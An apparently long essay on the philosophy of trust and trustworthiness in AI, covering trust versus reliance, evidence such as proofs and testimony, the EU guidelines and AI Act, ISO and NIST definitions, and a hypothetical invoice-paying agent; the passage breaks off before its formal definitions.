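# What trust in an AI system means, and whether it can be proven

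## What trust is, and why a guarantee seems to leave no room for it

Trust is an attitude in which one party relies on another for something and accepts that the other may fail. Trustworthiness is the property of the trusted party that makes it correct to trust that party in a given matter. Philosophers and social scientists developed both ideas mostly with people in mind. Governments, standards bodies and companies now apply the same words to artificial intelligence (AI), and some developers offer what they call proof that a system deserves trust.

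People often trust someone who isn't trustworthy, or distrust someone who is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, a survey of the philosophical literature, therefore distinguishes justified trust, where the person who trusts has good evidence, from well-grounded trust, where the other party really is trustworthy. If a careful investor's accountant is a clever fraudster, the investor's trust is justified but not well-grounded. Some writers on AI have since given "warranted trust" a formal definition. Any proof will concern whether an AI system is trustworthy, which is a separate question from whether people trust it.

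### Trust, reliance and the missing X

Reliance is broader than trust. In Richard Holton's account, to rely on something is to plan around the supposition that it will happen, which a person can do while doubting it. People rely on chairs, the weather and alarm clocks. Someone whose alarm clock breaks feels disappointed, but may feel betrayed if a friend forgets a promised wake-up call. Many philosophers take that difference in reaction as the mark of trust.

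We can rely on people, as well as objects, without trusting them. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the moral philosopher Annette Baier gives the example of Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock. If Kant had slept in one morning, he would have disappointed them but not let them down, because they had only relied on him and had never trusted him with anything.

Trust also has a scope. The usual formula is "A trusts B to do X", which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* illustrates with a neighbour whom one might trust to water a plant but not to look after a daughter. "Can AI be trusted?" has no answer as it stands because it specifies neither B nor X. B might be a trained model, the product a company has built around it, or the company itself. X might be adding up a column of figures or keeping medical records private.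 Someone could have overwhelming evidence for one pairing of B and X and none for another. A matters too, since an engineer who can read the source code has evidence that a customer lacks.

Not everyone accepts that the three-place form is the basic one, but a claim that somebody hopes to prove needs an X, and general confidence in a system doesn't supply one. Paul Faulkner points to infants, who trust their mothers with no particular task in mind. Jacopo Domenicucci and Holton compare trust to love: hardly anyone would analyse Antony's love for Cleopatra as having a third term. They may well be right about infants and lovers. Baier, who used a version of the form herself (A trusts B with some valued thing C), admitted that it distorts certain cases.

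### What trust adds to reliance

The sociologist Diego Gambetta's 1988 definition, which the literature review *Theoretical Foundations of Trust* quotes, treats trust as the probability A assigns to B performing an action, before A can monitor the action or regardless of whether A ever could. This definition is attractive because it makes trust a number that evidence can raise or lower. The philosopher Karen Jones calls such accounts risk-assessment views, and the standing objection to them is that they describe relying on an alarm clock as well as they describe trusting a friend.

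Russell Hardin, a political theorist, thought trust requires more than a good bet. In his account, which he called encapsulated interest, B is trustworthy when B wants to keep the relationship with A going and for that reason counts A's interests among B's own. This explains why people who expect to deal with each other again can often do business without affection. It also explains why trust can be weak online. In *Internet Capital*, Hardin (2004) argued that the internet works well for things people can readily check but badly for securing commitments, because relationships there usually lack the depth to support them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample to his account, in which a sexist employer treats the women on his staff well because he wants to keep them nearby to daydream about. He wants to maintain the relationship and behaves reliably, yet the women would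 not call him trustworthy if they knew why.

That case suggests that B's reasons matter, as Baier held. She imagined a shop where someone has poisoned the food, but customers with nowhere else to go keep buying. They rely on the new security guards to deter poisoners, and on the shopkeeper's concern for his profits. They *trust* the shopkeeper only so far as they count on him to want them unharmed. She first approximated trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will".

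Trust is hard to define in terms of goodwill. People seem to trust strangers without assuming any goodwill, and a confidence trickster, as Holton observed, relies on his victim's goodwill without trusting her. Jones at first added a condition to the account, that the trusted person will be "favorably moved by the thought" that someone is counting on them. She later gave up on goodwill because a definition broad enough to cover every case had become "a meaningless catchall" for any positive motive.

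Katherine Hawley's account of trust leaves out motives altogether. A trusts B to do X when A believes that B has a commitment to do X and relies on B to meet it. If a colleague always brings too much lunch and someone else eats the leftovers, the eater relies on the colleague but has no grounds for complaint on a day when nothing is left. If the two have made a habit of eating together and discussed tomorrow's menu, there may be a commitment, and going hungry may feel like a betrayal. The account also explains why declining to rely on someone need not be distrust, which requires believing that the person has a commitment and will not meet it. Andrew Kirton describes a hard case for this account, in which a naval veteran recalled the sinking of his ship. He had trusted his rescuers to *break* their commitment to save officers first, since the officers were fairly safe in lifeboats while enlisted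 men struggled in the water. The rescuers saved the officers first, and he felt betrayed.

Philosophers have not settled on a winner. What divides the accounts, for anyone who wants evidence, is whether it matters why B does X. Gambetta and Hawley can leave B's motive unknown. Baier cannot, and an outsider can check conduct much more easily than motive. (Whether software could have goodwill, or take on a commitment, is a dispute of its own.)

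### Trust as hope

A parent lends a teenager the family car, knowing that the teenager may well misuse it but hoping that the loan will make the teenager more responsible. Philosophers call this therapeutic trust. It is a problem for any theory on which trusting someone means believing that they will do what they are trusted to do, because the parent does not quite believe this.

Victoria McGeer (2008), in *Trust, hope and empowerment*, treats cases like this as the most substantial form of trust. The parent's hope shows the teenager a better version of himself, and he may grow into it. Pamela Hieronymi (2008), in *The Reasons of Trust*, disagrees, arguing that the usefulness of trusting someone is no evidence that the person is trustworthy. In her view, a teenager who learns that his parents lent him the car for his moral education could fairly object that they do not fully trust him.

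McGeer thinks such hope is reasonable when the teenager will probably respond to trust by earning it, because the parent then has grounds for believing he will prove trustworthy, despite his poor record so far. For that to work, the teenager has to know about the trust and care what his parents think. He also has to be able to drive already, since hope may make someone more willing to drive carefully but does little to improve their skill. Other philosophers allow a more practical justification: helping the teenager grow up may be worth risking a dented car, even at poor odds. On that view, the parent should consider how large the loss could be. J. Adam Carter's work on trust helps distinguish limiting the damage if the teenager fails from trying to stop him failing. Buying extra insurance is compatible with trusting him, but following him in a second car seems not to be.

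None of this helps with the alarm clock, which runs the same whatever its owner hopes.

### The puzzle of guarantees

In all these accounts, trust involves a risk, so if someone could guarantee that B will do X, A would have no need to trust B to do it. The philosopher Onora O'Neill made this point in the first of her 2002 Reith Lectures for the BBC, where she said that nobody has to take it on trust that 5 × 11 = 55. According to *The Moral Weight of Trust*, an essay from the Evangelical Lutheran Church in America, Baier argued in a later article that trust requires limited knowledge and limited control, so an all-knowing and all-powerful God would be unable to trust anyone.

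Monitoring also leaves less room for trust as it increases. If A trusts B to drive straight home from work and then secretly follows B the whole way, it is hard to say that A still trusts B. Baier called trust "a fragile plant" that may not survive an inspection of its roots, even if the roots were healthy beforehand.

Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2023), in *How much do you trust me?*, turned this intuition into a measure. In their account, X relies on Y for a goal they share and gives success a probability greater than zero. X may also plan to monitor Y, which includes stepping in as well as watching. They count only monitoring that takes X time or other resources, such as three hours a week spent supervising a doctoral student. How intensely X trusts Y depends on what X expects to gain, given that probability and the stakes, and on how much monitoring X plans. For the same expected gain, more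 monitoring means less trust, so a light check lowers trust but need not destroy it. Loi and colleagues do not claim to measure trustworthiness this way, and they note that monitoring can make Y more likely to succeed, so the supervised student may do better work while being trusted less.

Taken at face value, this means that nobody would trust a system that had a complete proof and was permanently inspected. That is less odd if we distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from trustworthiness, which is a property of the system, because the proof could still establish that the system is trustworthy. But it would still be strange if the evidence that ought to justify trust always eliminated it.

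One reply is that the word covers two attitudes. Faulkner distinguishes predictive trust, which is reliance plus the belief that B will do X, from affective trust, in which A also expects B to be moved by A's dependence. Evidence doesn't undermine predictive trust. Someone who reads a favourable inspection report on a bridge crosses it with more confidence. Affective trust is different, because a person who will believe a friend innocent only after seeing the proof has, in some sense, already stopped trusting the friend. Hardly anybody wants more than predictive trust in bridges and payroll programs, so the reply seems good enough for them. But predictive trust is very close to what Jones objected to in Gambetta, which was calling reliance trust, and anyone who adopts it should admit that "trustworthy" then means little more than "reliable".

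Another reply is that proof removes the need for trust on one point but creates a need for it elsewhere. O'Neill argued in the same lecture that guarantees are useless unless they lead to a trusted source, and that a longer chain of them is no better if it does not end in one. Her arithmetic example is also a rather special case, because anyone can check 5 × 11 in their head, but almost nobody can check a proof that runs to a hundred thousand lines. A person who lets a computer program check such a proof no longer trusts its author on that point, but now relies on the program and on whoever decided that the theorem says what people need to know. Instead of trusting B to do X, A now trusts C to have shown that B does X.

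Michael Bacharach and Gambetta describe a human version of this in their chapter of *Trust in Society*. People judge trustworthiness by signs, and must then decide whether to trust the signs. In a technical check, engineers call the corresponding thing the trusted base, which is everything that the check does not test but that must be right for the check to mean what it appears to mean.

Moving trust to C can help if C is a small program that thousands of people have already tried to break, or a person with no stake in the answer, but not necessarily if C works for B. Some trust also usually stays with B. Baier stressed that people who trust others nearly always leave them some discretion. A parent who sends a child to post a letter trusts him to do something sensible if the mailbox is sealed. A babysitter who repaints the nursery purple betrays the parents' trust, even if she meant well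 and they never thought to forbid it. A proof covers only what somebody wrote down beforehand, so A still depends on B in situations nobody anticipated.

### Four ways to show that B does X

A deductive proof shows that a conclusion follows from stated premises. It gives a stronger result than other kinds of evidence, but about a narrower claim. For example, it can establish that a program sorts every possible list correctly, including lists nobody has tried. Such a proof needs a specification, an exact statement of what the program must or must not do. When a computer checks the proof that a system meets its specification, engineers call this formal verification. The proof does not show that the specification was right, or that the physical machine behaves like its mathematical description.

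Cryptographic and hardware evidence mostly establishes identity. A digital signature lets anyone confirm that the holder of a secret key signed exactly this file, and changing a single character makes the check fail. Some chips can sign a statement of which software they are running, which is called attestation. This lets a user check that a distant server is running the program its maker published, but not whether that program is any good. It also assumes that the key has stayed secret and that the manufacturer built the chip correctly.

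Statistics can deal with systems that nobody knows how to specify. Testers count successes and failures, then estimate a failure rate with a margin of error. A thousand trials without a failure do not rule out a true failure rate of 0.3 percent, because a system with that rate would still pass them all about one time in twenty (0.997^1000 is roughly 0.05). The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and that later use will resemble them.

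Testimony is somebody's word, such as a company's report on its own product, an inspector's findings or a former employee's account. Philosophers disagree over what a listener needs before believing it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey, reductionists require independent reasons to think the speaker reliable, while anti-reductionists allow belief by default unless there is a reason against it. Faulkner argues that listeners want the truth while speakers want to be believed, and that these aims can diverge, which favours caution. Mona Simion replies that a speaker who wants to be believed may also want to tell the truth. This is a fair reply about ordinary conversation, but it is weaker when the speaker is selling the thing under discussion.

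Testimony is hard to avoid even where better evidence exists. Very few people will read the proof, verify the signature or count the trials themselves, and the rest hear the result from someone who did.

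## The European Union's guidelines for trustworthy AI and the objection that machines cannot be trusted

Much of the present talk about trustworthy AI goes back to the European Union (EU) guidelines, which set out what an AI system should be like before anyone calls it trustworthy. Several philosophers replied that no machine can be trustworthy, however well it works, and one of the guidelines' own authors agreed. If they are right, evidence about an AI system can show at most that it is reliable, and anyone who wants grounds for trust needs evidence about people.

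### The guidelines and the AI Act

In 2018 the European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed a High-Level Expert Group on AI with 52 members. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2019), who was one of them, counted 23 from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society, and pointed out that only four were philosophers. The group released a draft in December 2018, received more than 500 comments, and presented the final text the following April. According to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust, and robustness covers a system's social setting as well as its technology. The group also listed seven requirements:

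- **Human agency and oversight:** people can make informed decisions, and someone can supervise the system.
- **Technical robustness and safety:** the system is secure, accurate and reproducible, with a fallback plan in case something goes wrong.
- **Privacy and data governance:** the data are of good quality, and only people with a legitimate reason can get at them.
- **Transparency:** people can trace and explain decisions, and they know that they are dealing with an AI system and what its limits are.
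- **Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness:** the system avoids unfair bias and is accessible to people with disabilities.
- **Societal and environmental well-being:** the system benefits all human beings, including future generations, and its makers consider other living things.
- **Accountability:** someone can audit the algorithms, data and design, and people can obtain redress.

This list mixes different kinds of requirements. Accuracy is a property of software that engineers can measure. Redress depends on an organisation, so testing a model will not show whether a person it has harmed can get a hearing. It is hard to say what would show that a system benefits future generations.

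The group also wrote an assessment list to help organisations apply the requirements. Volunteers tried it out between June and December 2019, and the final version, known as ALTAI, came out in July 2020. Developers and organisations that deploy AI use the checklist to assess their own systems. This may well help them find faults, but anyone else who reads a completed checklist has to rely on the word of people with an interest in the result.

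The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI, then adopted the phrase but gave it a limited legal role. Tropmann-Frick, Gille and colleagues found in *Rethinking Trust in Responsible AI* (2025) that only two of the binding articles explicitly mention trustworthiness. Article 1 states the purpose of the law, and Article 95 concerns voluntary codes of conduct. The preamble repeats the seven requirements as non-binding principles. A company that sells an untrustworthy system therefore breaks the law only if it fails in a more specific duty, such as keeping records.

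### The argument against trusting machines

The objection has two premises:

1. Trusting someone to do something is more than predicting that they will do it. It means counting on their goodwill, or on a commitment of theirs, so that they could betray the trust as well as fail.
2. AI systems have no goodwill, cannot take on commitments and cannot betray anyone.

It follows that people can rely on AI systems but cannot correctly trust them. Many people do trust them, however. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) describes a study whose participants thought it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". The objectors can accept this finding, but would say that people who trust AI are making a mistake.

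Metzinger made the objection in a newspaper commentary when the guidelines appeared. In the extract reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he called the text a compromise he was "not proud" of, and also the best in the world on its subject. But he thought its guiding idea was "conceptual nonsense", since only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. His political complaint was that industry had invented the story of trustworthy AI as marketing. *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'* (Freiman, 2022) separates the two complaints. They are distinct, because a phrase can be good marketing and still make sense. Metzinger connects them when he writes that an untrustworthy company or government that acquires good, robust AI will be able to behave unethically more effectively. The quality of an AI system therefore gives other people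 no reason to trust whoever is using it.

Metzinger mostly asserted the first premise. Hatherley (2020) argued for it in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, starting from the distinction between trust and reliance. A thief relies on a householder to leave home at her usual time, but Brendan, who is chronically ill, trusts Dr Smith, who has looked after him for 15 years. Hatherley argues that an AI system cannot be trusted in this way, whether the trust depends on Dr Smith's motives or on her obligation to Brendan. The system has no motives, and if it misses a diagnosis and the patient dies, people will blame the designers, the supervising clinician or the hospital rather than the system. Hardin himself had written that he would not trust "a fully programmed automaton", even one built to discover and serve his interests.

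Hatherley worries that if diagnostic systems become more accurate than doctors, doctors will have to defer to them, and patients will increasingly depend on something that cannot care about them. How much patients lose seems to depend on how completely doctors defer. Hatherley grants that a stethoscope does no harm to trust, because the patient's trust rests on the doctor who interprets what it picks up. Patients can still trust the judgement of a doctor who chooses a diagnostic system carefully and notices when it goes wrong, but a doctor who only reads out the result exercises little judgement for them to trust.

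The philosopher Mark Ryan's *In AI We Trust* (2020) defines trust by five conditions. A trusts B to do X when A is confident that B will do it, believes B is competent, is vulnerable to B, could feel betrayed if B fails, and thinks B has the right sort of motive. Ryan argued that AI can meet the first three, since people can be confident in a self-driving car, the car can be competent, and its passengers are vulnerable to it. But it fails the last two because it has no emotions and nobody can hold it morally responsible. He limited his argument to narrow AI, meaning systems built for specific tasks, because he considered general AI speculative. Today's general-purpose models have made that limit outdated, but greater ability alone doesn't answer his objection, because he already accepted that AI can be competent.

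Both authors would replace "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI". This would lighten the burden of proof in one way, because a developer would have to show only that the system performs, not what its motives are. Ryan adds that calling a system trustworthy draws responsibility away from the people who build and use it, and that these people remain responsible for it.

Bryson reached a similar conclusion with a different argument in *AI & Global Governance* (2018). She holds that trust is a relationship between peers, and that software is not our peer. Her claim about trust looks too strong, since infants trust their mothers, but her other argument doesn't depend on it. She says nobody should *need* to trust an AI system, because engineers can build it so that people know how likely it is to do its task and can hold someone accountable when it causes damage. We have held banks and governments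 accountable for centuries, although they depend on human brains, which are harder to inspect than any software. Developers should therefore log who wrote which code and when, test before release and monitor afterwards, and they should be liable unless they can prove they did so.

Bryson is the clearest of the objectors about who must supply evidence. She puts the burden on the developer, who is liable if there is none. Her confidence that we can know how likely a system is to perform "the task assigned, and only that task" suits a program with one task better than it suits a chatbot. Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Healthy distrust in AI systems* that people use large language models far beyond anything the models were trained for, so the usual notion of reliability breaks down. The liability rule still works, since a court can ask whether a company tested its product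 even if no test could have covered every use.

### Whether trust needs goodwill or commitment

Anyone who defines trust as a probability, as Gambetta does, or who asks only for Faulkner's predictive trust, can reject the first premise. Ryan answers, much as Jones would, that trust in either of these senses is just reliance.

This disagreement is partly about the word "trust". Someone who says "I trust this calculator" and means that it gives right answers isn't wrong about calculators. But the word has other meanings, so a company that measures accuracy and advertises trustworthiness may get credit for qualities it hasn't measured.

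It isn't obvious how to establish even reliability when nobody understands how a system works. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025), a survey of the debate, compares two approaches. One is transparency, which often means using a second program to explain the first. But the second program may itself be wrong or biased, so someone has to check it, perhaps with a third. The other approach, computational reliabilism, judges a system without explaining its workings, by how well people have validated it, what science went into it and how it has stood up to debate among experts. This evidence comes from different sources, an advantage over a developer's checklist. The weakness is that a system can be reliable overall and still tell a patient with cancer that he is healthy, and it is unclear whether his doctor was entitled to depend on it.

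Andrea Ferrario and colleagues try to distinguish trust from reliance without mentioning motives. In their account, as Durán and Pozzi summarise it, a physician first checks a system's recommendations and judges how good they are. She has "simple trust" when she is ready to use the system without further checks, and the complete form of trust if she also judges the system trustworthy. Durán and Pozzi object that people often rely on things they never monitor, so stopping the checks does not obviously turn reliance into something else. Stopping them also does not improve the system. Simple trust is a fact about the physician, so a careless physician could have it in a bad system from the first day.

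C. Thi Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* (2022) is a more ambitious attempt. For Nguyen, to trust something in this sense is to rely on it without questioning its reliability. A climber who trusts her rope does not think about it as she climbs. People trust search engines and online calendars in the same way, and they have to, because nobody has time to question everything they depend on. Nguyen argues that when we stop questioning a thing, we treat it almost as part of ourselves, so even a phone can betray its owner, much as the owner's memory can.

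This seems to be the best reply to the first premise as a claim about *all* trust. It describes something real, goes beyond prediction, and applies to objects without pretending that they have feelings. An objector can still say that being let down by one's memory isn't being wronged, and that Baier had wrongdoing in mind. The reply also supports the EU's project less than it may appear to. Nguyen's theory concerns the attitude of trust, and he warns of a kind of gullibility in which people let outside resources into their thinking too quickly. Someone who has stopped questioning a resource is in no position to notice that it has changed, so the evidence that it deserves trust has to come from elsewhere, both before she stops questioning it and at intervals afterwards. For the rope, that means a manufacturer's tests and regular inspection. A calendar app can change overnight with an update,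 so someone would need to check it again after each one.

### Whether software can have obligations

Others accept that trust requires more than reliance but think AI systems can meet the further requirement. Georg Starke and colleagues attribute a minimal kind of agency to AI. Their example, borrowed from the sociologist Bruno Latour, is the Berlin key, which its owner cannot take out of the lock without locking the door. They argue that the key is an agent in a weak sense because it helps to discipline the household, and that if a key can be an agent, an AI system can be one too. Durán and Pozzi doubt that such weak agency could support the expectations that go with trust. The example may even count against the argument, because if a door key has this kind of agency, it cannot be what distinguishes Dr Smith from a thermometer.

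In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence* (2023), Simion and Kelp start from a general account of trustworthiness as a disposition to meet one's obligations. They argue that an AI system has obligations that come from its function, so their account does not require it to be an agent. As Choi summarises the conditions in *The Trustworthiness of AI*, an AI is trustworthy for a task if it is obliged to complete the task and sufficiently disposed to do so. The obligation can come from a design function, which is what the makers intended the system to do, or from an etiological function, which comes from a thing's history. Hearts have the function of pumping blood, and not of making a thumping noise, because pumping kept animals with hearts alive. A network trained to recognise cancer arguably gets a function in a similar way, since training preserves the settings that led to right answers.

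Simion and Kelp's account explains why only some changes in a machine's behavior give its user grounds for complaint, which reliability alone does not explain. A person who warms her hands on a laptop relies on it to run hot, but she has no complaint if a repair makes it run cooler, whereas she does if it loses her files. Hawley drew the same distinction between counting on a colleague's leftovers and counting on a lunch the two had planned. Simion and Kelp also use their account to explain why lists of requirements for trustworthy AI include things like safety, justice and explainability, which otherwise look like a collection of good things that committees happened to agree on. J. Adam Carter (2023), in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, agrees that the account handles cancer diagnosis elegantly, but he doubts that it extends straightforwardly to AI systems whose function is not to represent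 something correctly.

Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Honesty and Its Limits*. They are not convinced that a tool can have the commitments or obligations that would ground trustworthiness. The word "ought" has two uses. A kettle ought to boil water, and one that doesn't is a bad kettle, but it hasn't done anything wrong. Dr Smith ought to treat Brendan, and if she can't be bothered to, she has wronged him. Simion and Kelp's account seems to establish only the first kind of "ought" for AI. They could reply that trustworthiness never needed the second kind, but then a working kettle would also be trustworthy, and they would have to give up the betrayal that the first premise describes.

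Even so, the account may be good enough for most of what regulators want. To provide evidence under it, someone has to say what the system is for and then show that it is strongly disposed to do that. The developer is in the best position to say what the system is for. If the developer does so precisely, anyone who can test the system can check whether it has that disposition. A tester can work with "detects melanoma in photographs of skin", but not with "helps people with whatever they need".

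### Honest machines

Chatbot developers sometimes describe their own systems in terms of character. Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude describes honesty as a core part of the ethical character the company hopes Claude will have. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also bases a safety argument on honesty, but for a different design, the "Scientist AI", which he intends to have no agency.

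Nejati-Mehr and colleagues argue that Anthropic's position is consistent and Bengio's is not. They define an act as honest towards someone to the extent that it gives that person objective reasons to trust the agent to cooperate in whatever they are doing together. This covers playing fair at cards and keeping promises as well as telling the truth. Since trusting someone is a way of treating them as a person, calling a system honest presupposes that it is appropriate to treat the system as a person. Anthropic writes about Claude in roughly those terms, but Bengio cannot consistently write about the Scientist AI that way, because his case for its safety rests on its being only a tool. They advise him to call it reliable instead. A calculator can be reliable without being honest, and the Scientist AI could likewise reliably compute how probable something is, given its data and fixed starting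 assumptions.

Bengio could avoid this objection by using "honest" in a weaker sense. Owain Evans and colleagues defined an honest AI as one that states only what it believes, and perhaps a tool could meet that definition if "believes" meant only "internally computes as probable". Nejati-Mehr and colleagues consider the definition too weak, because a speaker can mislead people with true statements alone. In one of their examples, a man asks his girlfriend whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend that week. She truthfully answers that the ex-boyfriend has been ill for two weeks, but doesn't mention that she had a date with him the night before.

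The argument does not show that Claude can be trusted in the full sense. The paper takes no position on whether an AI system could be a person, and it allows that Anthropic's attitude to its model may be wrong. It does establish that a developer who rests a safety argument on honesty, in the paper's sense, must also show that the system is something to which honesty applies. A company's own description of its model's character is poor evidence of that. It is also unclear what an honest chatbot would owe anyone, since its social role is not clearly defined. A salesperson need not volunteer that the shop next door is cheaper, while a friend probably should, and the same chatbot may be asked to act as either.

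### Trusting the people behind the system

The remaining replies accept both premises but place the trust in people instead of the machine. On this view, someone who trusts a bridge not to fall down as she crosses it is really trusting the people who built it and those who maintain it. Freiman traces versions of the idea through several writers and quotes Joseph Pitt's slogan for it, "technology is humanity at work". Tropmann-Frick and colleagues likewise reserve trust for designers, developers and deployers, who can answer for failures, and require only that the software be reliable.

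Critics of the objection have asked why only individual human beings can be trusted. Matthias Braun and colleagues give guide dogs, prostheses and institutions as examples of other things that people trust. Institutions are the most difficult of these for Metzinger, because an institution such as the World Health Organization has no feelings but can make commitments and break them. If that is enough for trust, goodwill in the ordinary sense isn't necessary, and an objector has to explain why a program can't have commitments as an organisation can. Bryson's remarks on the law suggest an explanation. Legal deterrence works on people because they suffer when they lose money, liberty or status, and an organisation contains such people. She saw no way to build an AI system that deterrence would affect in the same way, and thought that AI systems with legal personhood would be "the ultimate shell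 company".

Trusting the people behind an AI system instead of the system itself doesn't ensure that the system works, because well-meaning people build things that fail. A patient could have good reason to trust a company's intentions but no reason to depend on its product. In *Network of AI and trustworthy* (2023), a reply to Simion and Kelp, Fei Song addresses this problem by requiring that the technology be reliable and that the other agents involved be trustworthy. Philip Nickel's account makes a similar division. When a physician lets a system estimate which patients will need intensive care after surgery, she hands over some of her discretion and expects the system to work as it should, but that expectation binds the designers rather than the system.

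These combined views look the most defensible, and they require the most evidence. Test results can support the claim about the technology. The claim about the company needs evidence of how it behaves when safety is expensive, whether it reports its own failures, and who can hold it accountable for them. A company can supply some of this, but its own assurance that it has good character is weak evidence for anyone who doesn't already trust it, so an outsider has to do at least part of the checking.

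### Acceptable risk

In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI Act* (2024), Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argue that the EU wrongly equates a system's trustworthiness with the acceptability of its risks. The AI Act does rely heavily on acceptability. Developers of high-risk systems must reduce the dangers until they judge the remaining risk acceptable, and for many such systems the developer also carries out the assessment that the law requires before sale. Laux and colleagues think the EU has adopted a simplistic idea of trust and is overselling what its rules can achieve. People may go on distrusting systems that deserve trust, or trust ones that don't.

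In an example from Paaßen and colleagues, a health insurer uses a program to estimate each customer's risk of future illness and raises premiums accordingly. Independent agencies have certified that the program meets every requirement on the list. A customer may still have good reason to distrust it, because the insurer makes money whenever the estimate is too high. The customer would have this reason even if the insurer had never overcharged anyone. Officials can decide whether a risk is acceptable overall without considering what this customer could lose.

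In the EU's defence, a law needs a threshold that officials can apply. An inspector can check whether a developer identified the hazards and reduced them, but could hardly certify the developer's goodwill. Most of the Act would be the same if its drafters had written "acceptable risk" wherever they meant trust, since the enforceable duties hardly use the word "trust". The insurer's customer lacks evidence about who sets the insurer's premiums, how an appeal works and whether anyone outside the company checks the sums. The program's developer could not supply that evidence.

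## The ISO definition of trustworthiness and what it asks an auditor to check

Standards bodies have defined trustworthiness as something a buyer could check, and have mostly left aside the question of whether a machine can be trusted. *Trustworthiness* (2022), a vocabulary published jointly by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines the word as "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". A note in the vocabulary applies the definition to products, services and data as well as to organisations, so software can be trustworthy in this sense without having goodwill or obligations.

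Suppose a firm uses an AI agent, a model that can act through other software, to pay its invoices. The agent may pay only suppliers on an approved list, and no more than 10,000 euros per invoice. What would an auditor need before calling this agent trustworthy?

### What "in a verifiable way" adds

The same vocabulary defines reliability separately, as the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. If the agent has kept both rules for a year, it has been reliable, whether or not anyone can tell. But if the firm kept no records, and three clerks made payments through the same bank login, nobody can show that the agent kept the rules, so it isn't trustworthy under the ISO definition. According to another note, verifiability includes measurability and demonstration by objective evidence, so the finance manager's impression that nobody has complained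 would not be enough.

"Stakeholders' expectations" also covers more than the firm's two rules. Suppliers expect the agent to pay them on time, and the finance manager expects it not to pay the same invoice twice. ISO/IEC lists fifteen characteristics, from accuracy to usability, that may matter depending on the context. Before an auditor can apply the definition, someone has to decide whose expectations count. Those expectations may conflict, since a supplier wants quick payment and the manager wants the agent to hold back anything unusual.

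The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines trustworthiness a little more strictly. Its guide *Engineering Trustworthy Secure Systems* (Ross, Winstead and McEvilley, 2022) defines trust as a belief that something meets certain expectations and can be relied upon. People can trust things that don't deserve it, perhaps because they have no alternative or because someone has misrepresented the evidence. The guide defines trustworthiness as a "demonstrated ability" to satisfy expectations. ISO's "verifiable" requires only that somebody could check, whereas "demonstrated" suggests that somebody has. A new invoice agent with excellent records that nobody has yet read might meet ISO's definition but not NIST's.

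Ross and colleagues write that trustworthiness "should not be assumed but rather substantiated", and they advise engineers to treat each component as untrustworthy until proven otherwise. But NIST doesn't use these terms uniformly. Its glossary also includes a definition from another NIST publication that makes trust a characteristic of the trusted thing, which is close to what Ross and colleagues call trustworthiness.

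### Whether verifiability belongs in the definition

Two firms could run identical copies of the agent on identical invoices, with one firm keeping full records and the other keeping none. Both agents would make the same payments, yet by ISO's definition only the one with records would be trustworthy. This is odd, because we ordinarily treat evidence as a way to find out that someone is trustworthy, not as part of what the word means. An honest bookkeeper doesn't become less honest when a fire destroys her ledgers, even though she can no longer prove her honesty.

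The definition also blurs the distinction between justified and well-grounded trust. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (Baltes, Speith and colleagues, 2025) describes someone who trusts a good system by luck, so their trust is well-grounded but not justified. Under ISO's definition, if nobody could have checked the system, it wasn't trustworthy, so the person's trust wasn't well-grounded either.

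Peter Neumann, a computer scientist whom Ross and colleagues quote, defines trustworthiness differently, as being worthy of trust to fulfil whatever critical requirements apply. He adds that *measures* of trustworthiness are meaningful only if those requirements are complete and well defined enough, and can be evaluated accurately. His definition doesn't require trustworthiness itself to be measurable, which seems right as an account of the concept, since a thing can have a property that nobody has managed to measure.

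There is still a good case for ISO's wording in a standard. The standard's stated purpose is to help people communicate about trustworthiness and judge whether a product meets their expectations. A property that nobody can detect doesn't help a buyer compare two invoice agents, and any vendor could claim it without being disproved. The wording also affects what engineers build, because they have to include record-keeping from the start. A firm that didn't record last year's payments can't go back and record them. Checking can also improve a system over time. If a duplicate payment shows up in the accounts, the firm can recover the money and fix the fault.

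*Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (Pranav V, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) takes a middle position, treating verifiability as one of five properties that may need evidence. How much each matters depends on how people use the agent. In the paper's example, if a developer reads a software patch before accepting it, the main questions are whether it is correct and whether it fits the surrounding code. If an agent installs the same patch unreviewed, the main concern is the damage from a failure, because the fault may go unnoticed until the software breaks. Likewise, an invoice agent that only drafts payments for a clerk to approve needs less evidence than one that sends the money itself.

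The firm needs evidence both that the agent has never overpaid anyone and that the firm would know if it had. ISO's definition works well as a rule about what a vendor may advertise, but less well as a description of the agent itself.

### Trust that a contract will hold

Jacovi and Miller (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish trustworthiness from the evidence for it and ask how the two should be connected. Their model begins with risk. The finance manager can trust the agent only if she thinks a wrong payment would be bad and could happen. If she checks every payment before it goes out, she hardly depends on the agent, so the question of trust barely arises.

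They build on Hawley's account of trust as belief in a commitment. They hold that all trust in AI is trust that the system will keep some contract, and that anyone discussing that trust has to make the contract explicit. The contract can be any useful behaviour, including each of the EU's seven requirements. It also includes the context, since an agent may read typed invoices well and handwritten ones badly.

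Overall accuracy is often the wrong contract. Jacovi and Miller describe a model that chooses between two answers and is right half the time, no better than chance. An explanation then reveals that it does better on some kinds of case than on others. Its overall accuracy hasn't changed, but a user who can tell these cases apart can now trust it on the kinds it handles well.

For the invoice agent, the contract C is the firm's two rules. The definitions then follow, for a person H and an AI model M:

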